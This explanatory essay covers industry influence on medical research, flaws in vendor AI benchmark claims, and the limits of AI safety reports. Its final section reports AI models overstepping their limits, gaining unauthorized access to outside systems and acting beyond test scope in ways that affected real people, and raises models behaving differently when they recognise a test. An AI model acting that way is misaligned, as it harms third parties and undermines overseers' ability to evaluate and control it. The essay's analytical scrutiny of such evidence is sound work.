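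Bernisson (2026), in *A portrait of commissioned literature*, points out that estimates like these are old and gives newer figures based on 29,911 commissioned papers. Most of them acknowledge help from medical writers, so the collection can't show how many papers hide it. But 4,784 came from the communications firms' own websites and from company documents in a public archive, and only 18 percent of those mentioned such a firm in the acknowledgments. About a third listed one as an author's affiliation, mostly because of one organization, the Research Triangle Institute.

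Publishers have a stake in this business too. InScience Communications, the firm that appeared most often in Bernisson's acknowledgments, belongs to Springer Nature, and at least 119 of the papers it worked on were published in Springer Nature journals. Shared ownership doesn't make those papers wrong, but it does recall *Radium*, the journal that Standard Chemical's subsidiary published for doctors. At least one other case was as blatant as *Radium*. A 2009 court case revealed that Elsevier's *Australasian Journal of Bone and Joint Medicine* had carried what amounted to disguised advertisements for Vioxx.

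### Funding the scientists who already agree

Ghost management depends on academics who will lend their names. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how a company can bias a field even if every scientist in it is honest and independent. Its example is a class of drugs that suppress arrhythmias (irregular heartbeats). Because arrhythmias set off most heart attacks, it seemed likely that suppressing them would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed this in 1979, warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse, and his group tested them by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and tested the drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular. That took days or weeks, while a study of survival took years and cost far more.

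Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies canceled his contracts. Morganroth kept using his earlier methods and published many papers. Manufacturers organized a conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs and arranged for him to chair it. During the 1980s, even researchers without industry money adopted the heartbeat test. In 1989, a large randomized trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

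Holman and Bruner see no sign that industry money changed Morganroth's views, which were the same before and after he received it. Several industry-funded researchers also helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. The companies had picked scientists whose honest methods suited them, a process Holman and Bruner call industrial selection.

To check that this could work without corruption, they simulated a community of 20 scientists. Patients do well 50 percent of the time without the drug and 45 percent with it. Each scientist's method has a fixed bias, drawn at random, that makes the drug look better or worse than it is. The scientists test whichever option they believe is better and revise their beliefs using their own results and their colleagues'. A company gives money to anyone whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is. The money only pays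 for more trials and has no effect on the scientist's opinions.

Scientists who run more trials have more influence on both colleagues and newcomers. Scientists occasionally leave the community, and each replacement copies the method of an existing member, with a probability equal to that member's share of all the trials. Suppose a newcomer joins 19 scientists who each run 75 trials a round. Each has about a 5 percent chance of being copied. If a company pays one of them for 100 extra trials, that scientist's chance rises to about 11 percent. Over many rounds the funded scientist's biased method spreads, and Holman and Bruner found that even modest funding made the community considerably less likely to settle on the right answer.

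They also tested an obvious remedy, an independent agency that funds the most productive scientists. It made the problem worse, because the company's money had made its favorites more productive. The agency helped if it ignored industry-funded work when judging productivity, but in practice it would have to know which work industry had funded.

The simulation shows that a company can corrupt science without corrupting researchers, but the Vioxx article and the guilty pleas over OxyContin show that some companies do more than select. *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, a discussion of idealized models, therefore goes too far when it cites this result as refuting the claim that industry funding corrupts science by corrupting researchers. Industrial selection may still explain part of what Cochrane found, since it would produce favorable results from studies that pass the usual checks.

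The simulated company unrealistically knows in advance how every scientist's method is biased. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, suspected that this assumption produced the result. They built a version with 100 scientists in which the company starts out knowing nothing and learns only from the results of the studies it pays for. To their surprise, the company could still disrupt the scientists' agreement on the truth, and when methods varied a great deal, it could even lead them to agree on the opposite. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random made this harder, but in some runs the scientists still failed to agree on the truth. Both funders could support as many scientists as they liked, which overstates what a public agency could fund in competition with the drug industry.

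In both versions the company needs a variety of methods to choose from. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending pharmaceutical science*, argues that drug approval rules limit industrial selection by narrowing the range of methods researchers can use. The argument is fair for current rules, but it depends on regulators choosing a good method. The FDA oversaw the testing of the heartbeat drugs, and the FTC had a single standard test for cigarettes.

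### Passing on only the convenient results

A company can mislead people even more cheaply without interfering in research, by circulating only the results it likes. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) call this selective sharing in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. They took the idea from the tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized research favorable to smoking.

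In their model, scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that is better, although nobody knows that yet. Policymakers do no research of their own. They hear from some of the scientists and from a sponsor that wants to protect the old treatment. The sponsor sees every study and forwards only those in which the new treatment worked less than half the time.

If the new treatment really works 60 percent of the time and each study has ten patients, about 17 percent of the studies will show four or fewer successes by chance. The sponsor will therefore get about 17 misleading studies out of 100 without altering any results. In those 17 studies, the treatment will have worked for roughly 61 of 170 patients, or 36 percent, compared with about 600 of 1,000 across all 100 studies.

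The policymakers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for taking account of new evidence. If they think the true success rate must be either 60 or 40 percent, each success multiplies the odds in the new treatment's favor by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. A typical honest study has six successes and four failures, a surplus of two successes. The sponsor's 17 studies together have a surplus of about 48 failures. A policymaker would have to hear directly from about 24 of the 100 scientists to cancel out the sponsor's studies. This calculation counts a misleading study twice if a policymaker receives it from both a scientist and the sponsor, as the main version of the model does. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the sponsor had less influence but the pattern was much the same.

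Larger studies would usually leave the sponsor with nothing to forward. If each study had 100 patients, fewer than 2 percent of studies would show fewer than 50 successes. The same 1,000 patients would make up ten such studies, and there would be about a five in six chance that none of them was useful to the sponsor. Adding more small studies can help the sponsor, because it gets more material to forward, while a policymaker with time to listen to only a few scientists gains nothing from the extra studies. In many of the simulations, every scientist reached the right answer while policymakers became nearly certain of the wrong one.

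Weatherall and colleagues present this as a model of manufactured doubt, in which the sponsor attacks a good treatment. The same arithmetic applies when a company wants to create confidence in a bad one. If a drug works only 40 percent of the time, about 17 percent of ten-patient studies will show six or more successes, and the company can send those to doctors.

A sponsor can also run its own studies and publish only the helpful ones, which Weatherall and colleagues call biased production. This works best when the studies are as small as possible. With money for 1,000 patients, a sponsor trying to discredit the good treatment could in theory run 1,000 studies of one patient each and report only the 400 or so failures. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly show that the treatment works. But the sponsor often does better with selective sharing, which costs less and lets it cite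 independent scientists.

Well-meaning journalists can produce a milder version of the effect. When a simulated journalist reported one study from each side every round for balance, policymakers still moved toward the truth, but much more slowly than if they had seen every study.

### Where the models stop applying

Weatherall and colleagues argue that their model describes something that could happen, and that the historical record makes it likely that it did. They don't claim to have measured the tobacco industry's influence. Their averages leave out the runs in which the scientists themselves settled on the wrong answer, as many as 10 percent in the worst case.

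Their policymakers take every study at face value, no matter who sent it. Suppose a less gullible policymaker knew that scientists had done 100 studies of ten patients each, and that the sponsor forwards every unfavorable one, meaning any with four or fewer successes. If the treatment worked only 40 percent of the time, about 63 of the studies would have been unfavorable, so receiving just 17 would be strong evidence that the treatment was good. But this reasoning requires knowing how many studies were done, and doctors reading about antidepressants did not know that.

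Selective sharing also only works if some results are misleading, and few will be if a treatment has a large effect or the studies are big. Industrial selection doesn't have that limitation, since a biased method gives the same wrong answer however many patients a study includes. Thousands more patients in the heartbeat studies would only have made doctors more confident that the drugs produced a regular heartbeat.

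Neither model covers what happened to Porter and Jick's letter. In both, the simulated scientists and sponsors pass results along intact, and everyone understands which question a result answers. People who cited the letter repeated its count accurately but didn't mention whom Porter and Jick had counted. A hospital survey ten times the size would have been just as easy to misuse.

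## How far can a vendor's own benchmark scores be trusted?

A score in a vendor's launch table can be an accurate count, as Porter and Jick's was. But the vendor chooses the test, the testing conditions and which other scores appear beside it. Meta's launch of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 is a useful example because outsiders retested much of what it announced. Meta said that one model, Maverick, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks. It also reported a rating of 1417 on a public leaderboard for "an experimental chat version" in the launch text, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

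### From the test to the launch table

Vendors choose which benchmark scores to announce. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025 and found 231 benchmarks. For 63.2 percent of those benchmarks, only one developer highlighted a score, and 38.5 percent appeared in a single release. Even the most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. The study left out system cards, which might contain more results in common. But *SLR-Eval* (2026), a survey of coding tests, included them and still found 26 public coding benchmarks in 39 releases from six companies.

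Vendors can have good reasons to drop a test. The newest leading models have no reported score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, because the best models get more than 90 percent and the exam no longer separates them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns against reading such gaps as signs of poor performance, but adds that a developer may also leave out a benchmark for strategic reasons. Outsiders can't tell from a missing score which reason applies.

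A score also depends on the harness, the setup used to run the model on the test. To compare just six models, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) had to fix a level of reasoning effort, a limit of 16,000 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning per model call, and a separate limit on the total for each task. A vendor can set such limits as high as it can afford. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The model did solve the puzzles, but few customers would pay that much for the answers.

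A benchmark score depends on the number of attempts, as in the insurance example, and on the rule for combining them. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of solving each problem in one attempt. With five independent attempts, it will pass about 68 percent of the problems if at least three answers must be right, and about 99 percent if one right answer is enough. A vendor could accurately report 60, 68 or 99 percent for the same model.

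Small scoring rules can change a model's score considerably. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, at first gave Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, 36 points on an index combining seven tests. Scout rose to 43 after the firm began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A", while Maverick, the larger model, gained only one point. The firm's original scoring rule had understated Scout's performance, so a vendor that disputes an independent score may be right.

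The vendor also chooses which rival models to compare its own with. Meta's summary compared Maverick with Gemini 2.0 Flash rather than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model already available. That was defensible, since Maverick was cheap to run and Meta claimed only that it was the best in its class. The comparison with GPT-4o depended more on the choice of tests. On Artificial Analysis's original index, GPT-4o scored 50 and Maverick 49. If a vendor copies a rival's score from that rival's own announcement, the two models' scores may come from different test harnesses.

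### The best of 27 variants

Meta's rating of 1417 came from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor to the site types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength. A model with a 20-point lead over another should win about 53 percent of the votes between them, and one with a 100-point lead about 64 percent.

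Every rating contains some luck, because it depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. A company that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest rating will tend to publish a lucky one. Suppose it tests N equally good versions, and each rating has a normally distributed random error with standard deviation s. With two versions, the higher rating will be 0.56s above the true level on average. This excess grows slowly as N rises, as the table shows.

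| Variants tested | Average excess of the best rating | If s is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 6 |
| 10 | 1.5s | 15 |
| 27 | 2.0s | 20 |
| 50 | 2.2s | 22 |

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies could do this. They collected about 5,800 of Arena's head-to-head comparisons between January and March 2025 and looked for unreleased models under false names. They found 27 from Meta, all in the month before Llama 4 came out, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. The version that the NeurIPS machine learning conference accepted also reports 27 private variants from one provider.

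Meta's unpublished ratings are like the antidepressant trials that were never published in a journal. Singh and colleagues couldn't see those ratings, so they can't say how much Meta gained. Several of them work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose that their experience submitting those models led to the study.

To measure the luck directly, they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the operators. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies an s of roughly 10 if they are the usual 95 percent margins.

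The leaderboard's operators rejected much of the study. In Arena's *Our Response*, they pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference in their ratings is ordinary statistical noise. That's correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company exploits that noise when it publishes the best of many ratings.

Arena had a better case against the study's simulation, objecting that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. By the arithmetic above, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, both well above the noise in the real ratings. Arena put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

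Arena also argued that this bias fades as new votes come in. If the site pools old and new votes, an 11-point bias will fall to about 5.5 points after another 3,000 votes and below 3 after another 9,000. A rating based only on votes cast after the company made its choice would not have this bias.

Real variants also differ in quality. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and s is still 10, the highest of 27 scores will be about 45 points above the average. On average, about 36 of those points will come from a better model and 9 from luck. This supports Arena's claim that large gains have to come from real improvements. But the improvement is in the model's ability to win votes on Arena, and a rival that enters only one variant doesn't get the same chance to find its best one.

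Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply didn't address the cherry-picking. Arena had said that it published a score only for the model a company released. That rule doesn't stop a company from testing dozens of models and releasing the one with the highest score. According to The Decoder, Arena called pre-release testing a legitimate way to find the variant that best suits users.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. Arena had published rules in March 2024 for testing unreleased models and said any company could use them. But in its reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that companies could test several variants, so the earlier rules evidently hadn't made that clear.

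The operators made changes. In May, LMArena (2025) issued a policy that if a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, the released model's rating would be called "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. It also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard. By April 2026, the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied a similar label to any model that a company had tested anonymously, regardless of the number of variants, but no longer specified how many fresh votes were enough. Neither that policy nor the more recent *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adopts the study's two strongest proposals, to publish every variant's score and to cap the number of variants tested at once, for example at three.

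### The wrong Llama

The 1417 rating, which put Maverick second on the leaderboard, belonged to an experimental version and not the one people could download. Testers soon noticed that the public version behaved differently. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the standard version, it ranked 32nd, The Decoder reported on April 12. Neighboring models often had close ratings, but luck is an unlikely explanation for a 30-place drop when Meta had tuned the experimental version to please voters.

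Meta's launch text called the tested model an "experimental chat version", and its name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customized models, but that Meta didn't tell readers the result came from a different model than the freely available one. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer. Repeating the rating as "Llama 4 Maverick scored 1417" would have omitted "experimental", the one word indicating the difference.

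Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account, summarized in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, fits what LMArena found. But the operators' tests are better evidence, because LeCun had also said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving on bad terms with its new AI leadership.

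### When the questions leak

Some testers also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the company's generative AI work, strongly denied it and blamed early technical problems for the uneven results. The leaderboard dispute is not evidence against his denial, because visitors to Arena write their own questions.

Contamination means that test items are in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, since vendors train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks are public. If a model would answer 60 percent of a test correctly without help and has memorized the answers to a tenth of it, it will score 64 percent, or 72 percent if it has memorized three tenths. The vendor may not know which part of the score came from memory.

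Comparing a model's results on older and newer questions can show whether it memorized the answers. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 check in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave OpenAI's GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems added before September 5, 2021, but none of those added later. A drop to zero after a particular date is hard to explain except by memorization. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the result doesn't show how well current models program, but the same comparison works on any model whose test questions have dates.

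Vendors could also search their training data for test questions and report what they find. Eriksson and colleagues cite an October 2024 study by Zhang and others, which found that vendors had reported on such overlap for only 9 of 30 models. For the other 21, a reader could not tell from the vendor's documents whether the training data contained test questions.

A vendor can also raise a score by training on questions that merely resemble the test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on data containing different shares of Arena conversations. When the share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test made from Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other kinds of tasks.

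Arena replied that the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human voters, because Arena-Hard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge. That's a fair objection to the size of the effect. But companies do get these conversations when their models take part, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. Using this data makes the leaderboard a poorer guide to a model's other abilities. It isn't contamination in the strict sense, since the questions aren't the same, and a company may reasonably want to learn what people ask.

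### What the public record leaves out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that gathers published results and flags missing information. By June 2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organizations. Its main source is a repository that volunteers help to fill, so its coverage is incomplete, and it overrepresents English-language tests and large models.

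Almost all of the results (96.5 percent) lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test. Ordinary benchmarks had only two required details: the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of the model's output. Each was missing in more than nine cases out of ten. Tests of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, also needed a description of the harness, the plan for the test and its limits.

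The figure shows that outsiders usually can't repeat a test from the public record alone. A missing setting doesn't make a score false, since the company may have run a careful test and left the temperature out of its announcement, or published the setting somewhere the system didn't search. Even a score published with both settings could be wrong, and it might not be reproducible, because the minimal list omits details such as the hardware and the random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of chance choices).

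Vendors reported fewer of the basic details than outsiders did. The researchers found 180 combinations of a model and a benchmark that both the vendor and someone else had reported. The vendors' entries contained none of the basic details, while the outsiders' contained 16.6 percent of them on average. The sample is small compared with the 102,000 results, and the outsiders also left out most of the details.

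The system also found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs. That party is often an outsider, so the general lack of repeat testing is a larger problem than unchecked claims by vendors. Of the 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5, 186 came from third parties and 27 from the company. Only OpenAI had reported the model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Results that only the vendor had reported made up 15.1 percent of those on agent benchmarks, 12.5 percent on general ones and 0.8 percent on safety ones.

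Where several organizations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5 percent of the scale's full range in 94 of 181 groups of results (51.9 percent). On a test scored from 0 to 100, that is a gap of more than five points. On AIME 2025, which has 30 questions, a difference of two correct answers is enough. The sample is small, and people may be more likely to retest models whose scores look doubtful.

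The researchers also give a much lower figure. Only 7.2 percent of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs that more than one party reported showed such a difference, presumably because most of those pairs had no shared measurement to compare.

A disagreement between reported scores doesn't show that any of them is wrong. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7 percent on the site LLM Stats to 98.9 percent from Artificial Analysis. Differences in the harness, the software used to run the test, probably explain much of that gap.

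Other disagreements may come from how the system matches names. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it lists two scores for Llama 3.2: 20.9 percent from Hugging Face and 61.8 percent from Arcadia Impact. But Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, and the two organizations may have tested different ones. When the researchers checked a sample, the system had identified the benchmark correctly only 77.4 percent of the time. Such mistakes can create false disagreements, and can also hide real second reports by listing one benchmark as two.

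### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

Even if a vendor discloses every setting and outsiders reproduce the score exactly, the test may not measure the ability it is named for. Researchers call this the problem of construct validity. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed roughly 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 and found this problem throughout. Because they looked specifically for studies that criticize benchmarks, their review is good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often it does.

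One of their examples is a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of its training X-rays showed patients who already had a chest drain, which is the treatment for a collapsed lung, and the model had learned to spot the drain. When researchers removed those images, its performance fell by more than 20 percent. The original score was correct for the test images, but a doctor needs to find patients who haven't been treated yet.

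Professional exams have a similar weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom the review quotes, point out that practicing law involves much more than answering exam questions. A person who passes the bar exam has usually learned many other skills, so the exam is a reasonable sign of them, but a language model may pass without having them.

More recently, Meta advertised that Llama 4 Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once. The Decoder reports that in a test by Fiction.live, which asks questions about the plot of long stories, Scout answered only 15.6 percent correctly at 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6 percent. Some of Scout's errors may have come from the early technical problems that Al-Dahle described. But Meta's number covered only how much text the model can accept, which is different from how much it can follow.

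Vendors add to the confusion when they categorize the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7 percent of the releases that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases, and Alibaba at one point filed it under "text".

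The broadest benchmark labels deserve the most suspicion. People cite GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA benchmark, to support inflated claims about reasoning, but it consists entirely of chemistry, physics and biology questions. Its creators wanted hard questions for experiments on how people can supervise an AI whose answers they can't easily check. Humanity's Last Exam is supposed to cover the frontier of human knowledge, but 41 percent of it is mathematics.

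A label can also be too broad when one test stands for a whole subject. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) finds that the accuracy score from BBQ, a question-answering test about social stereotypes, was the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Coding has many benchmarks, but in 24 of the 26 that *SLR-Eval* classified, the task fixes in advance what the program should do. None of them has public documentation describing tasks in which the model must judge whether the requirement itself makes sense, as a good programmer often would.

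Errors in the answer key are a simpler problem, and vendors have been slow to react to them. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. In the announcements Baack and colleagues studied, more than 60 percent of the mentions of that exam came after the report. Chemistry and biology make up about 18 percent of the exam, so the disputed answers would affect roughly 5 percent of it. An error of that size hardly matters for a model that scores 20 percent, but it matters a great deal when comparing two models near the top.

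### Why rankings may still be useful

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most of these criticisms but still defends benchmarks. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes a simple method. Researchers split their data in two, let developers do anything they like with the training part, and rank the models on the other part. Developers who keep competing on the same test would be expected to adapt to its quirks, making their scores less and less meaningful. Yet the field made enormous progress this way, and Hardt wants to explain why.

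One answer is that the ranking matters more than the score. The best-known evidence comes from Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who made a new test for ImageNet, a benchmark in which models identify what is in a photograph. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* reports that scores fell on the new, harder pictures, but the models stayed in much the same order. For example, two models that scored 80 and 77 percent on the old test might score 70 and 67 on the new one. It would be wrong to treat 80 percent as the first model's general accuracy, but the old test would still have identified the better model.

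The AIMS Lab calls the ImageNet result "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks". The ranking of models can change if developers train for a particular test, if models satisfy the scoring rule without doing the task, or if all the models score near the maximum. Llama 4's experimental version is a good example of training for a particular test. Contamination would also distort a ranking if some models had seen more of the questions than others. ImageNet researchers knew what their models had trained on, but outsiders usually don't know that about a commercial language model.

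Participants in *Are AI Benchmarks Doomed?*, a discussion at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, disagreed about how useful benchmarks remain. One thought they now explain less of what people want to know but are still informative. Another said this was closer to a golden age for benchmarks, because there is more to measure in more capable models. These views are compatible, since a new test of difficult work can be very informative about which model does it better, even if nobody should take the percentage literally.

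Hardt's defense applies best when one tester runs every model on the same questions in the same way. Many launch tables don't meet that condition. For the 146 benchmarks that only one developer highlighted in 2025, any ranking against rivals depends on scores the developer chose to supply. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks it had created itself. A company's own test can still show whether its new model is better than its previous one, if the company ran both with the same harness and didn't train the new one on the questions.

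## What can a system card show about safety?

In a launch table, a vendor reports a model's test results, but in a system card it also has to argue about what the model won't do, such as help someone build a biological weapon or work against the company that runs it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls this an "evidence-of-absence" problem. A score of 99.9 percent would be excellent on a programming benchmark, but on a safety test the 0.1 percent of failures matters most.

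### What Google and Anthropic publish

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. It starts with the safeguards on the model, then covers the main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. For each kind of misuse, Google describes how the harm might happen, compares the model with a "critical capability level" that Google itself defined, reports on testing by outside organizations and draws a conclusion. Other chapters cover how easily users can get around the safeguards and whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions.

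*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on September 30. Google opened it to everyone on October 13 and presented its safety work the same day in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google was slower with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the model's card came out weeks after its release, and that an AI governance expert called the card "meager". People who adopted the model in those first weeks had no card to read.

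Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes system cards, but it presents its case on catastrophic risk in a separate, broader document, the *Risk Report* (2026). The report was published on August 14 and covers the company's models as of July 15, including one it hadn't released. It addresses automated research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. The misalignment chapter contains eight numbered claims and a list of limitations.

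Company employees write these documents, and much of the review is internal. For an earlier risk report, Anthropic gave its own "Stress-Testing Team" the passages it had cut from the public version. The August report includes a review by Claude, one of the models under assessment. Outsiders also review parts of the evidence, but readers can't always follow their reasoning. When METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to prevent other developers from benefiting from confidential information.

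### Results, thresholds and conclusions

A measured result describes what happened in a particular test. In one evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had enabled internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic reported these figures in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published alongside a report from AISI.

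A threshold judgment is a decision about whether a model has crossed a line, usually one the vendor drew. Anthropic changed two of its thresholds before the August report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. The changes may have been improvements, but a reader who finds "below the threshold" in two successive reports can't assume the phrase means the same thing in both.

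A conclusion about real-world risk is a forecast of what will happen when people use the model. Someone can accept that forecast while disputing the company's judgment about whether the model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

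A short evaluation from June 2026 shows how much a conclusion about a model can depend on inference from test results. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D" for leading-edge projects lasting several weeks.

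To reach that conclusion, METR had to assume that its tasks resemble real research at an AI company. It also acknowledged that the tasks were not hard enough to show the limits of the model's abilities, so the scores alone can't support the word "unable". METR also relied on the model's mistakes, the trend in earlier models, and a little information from Anthropic suggesting that Mythos 5 was on that trend. It wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

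METR doesn't sell AI models, so marketing can't explain why its conclusion goes further than its result. Any tester who wants to say something useful about the world has to go beyond the scores. But someone who cited the evaluation as proof that Mythos 5 can't automate research would be dropping "probably", "fully" and "reliably" and presenting a careful guess as fact.

### How much a clean result is worth

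Many safety findings amount to "we found no evidence of dangerous behavior". How reassuring that is depends on how likely the test was to find the behavior if it was there.

Suppose experts think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has some dangerous tendency, and that a test would catch the tendency half the time and never raise a false alarm. Among 1,000 such models, 200 would have the tendency, and the test would catch 100 of them. The other 900 models would get a clean result, but 100 of those would still be dangerous. A clean result therefore lowers the risk from 20 percent to about 11 percent. The vendor could report a clean result in the same words if the test caught nine dangerous models in ten, which would lower the risk to about 2 percent, or only one in ten, which would leave it at about 18 percent.

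A second test helps if it can catch dangerous models the first one missed. If two tests each catch half of the dangerous models and their misses are unrelated, the risk that a model passing both is dangerous falls to about 6 percent. If they miss the same models, the risk stays at 11 percent.

Anthropic uses four narrower claims to argue that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Two of the claims, based on experience with earlier models and on the company's alignment tests, are that such misalignment is unlikely. The other two, which concern deliberately adversarial training and the way Anthropic trained these particular models, are only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Four moderately reassuring arguments can add up to a strong one, unless they would all fail for the same reason. Models may behave differently when they recognize a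 test, which could weaken several of the arguments at once.

A small test can also miss common behavior. In AISI's evaluation, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21 percent of runs. If every run carried that risk, a tester who did only three runs would have had about an even chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions, and one who did ten would have had about a one in ten chance. Rare behavior is much harder to catch. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss it about 90 percent of the time, but it would happen about 100 times in a million conversations with the public.

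Anthropic's search of its own records was incomplete. On July 30, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff discovered some that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident.

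Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is far better evidence than the earlier search provided, although it depends on Claude to recognize its own misconduct.

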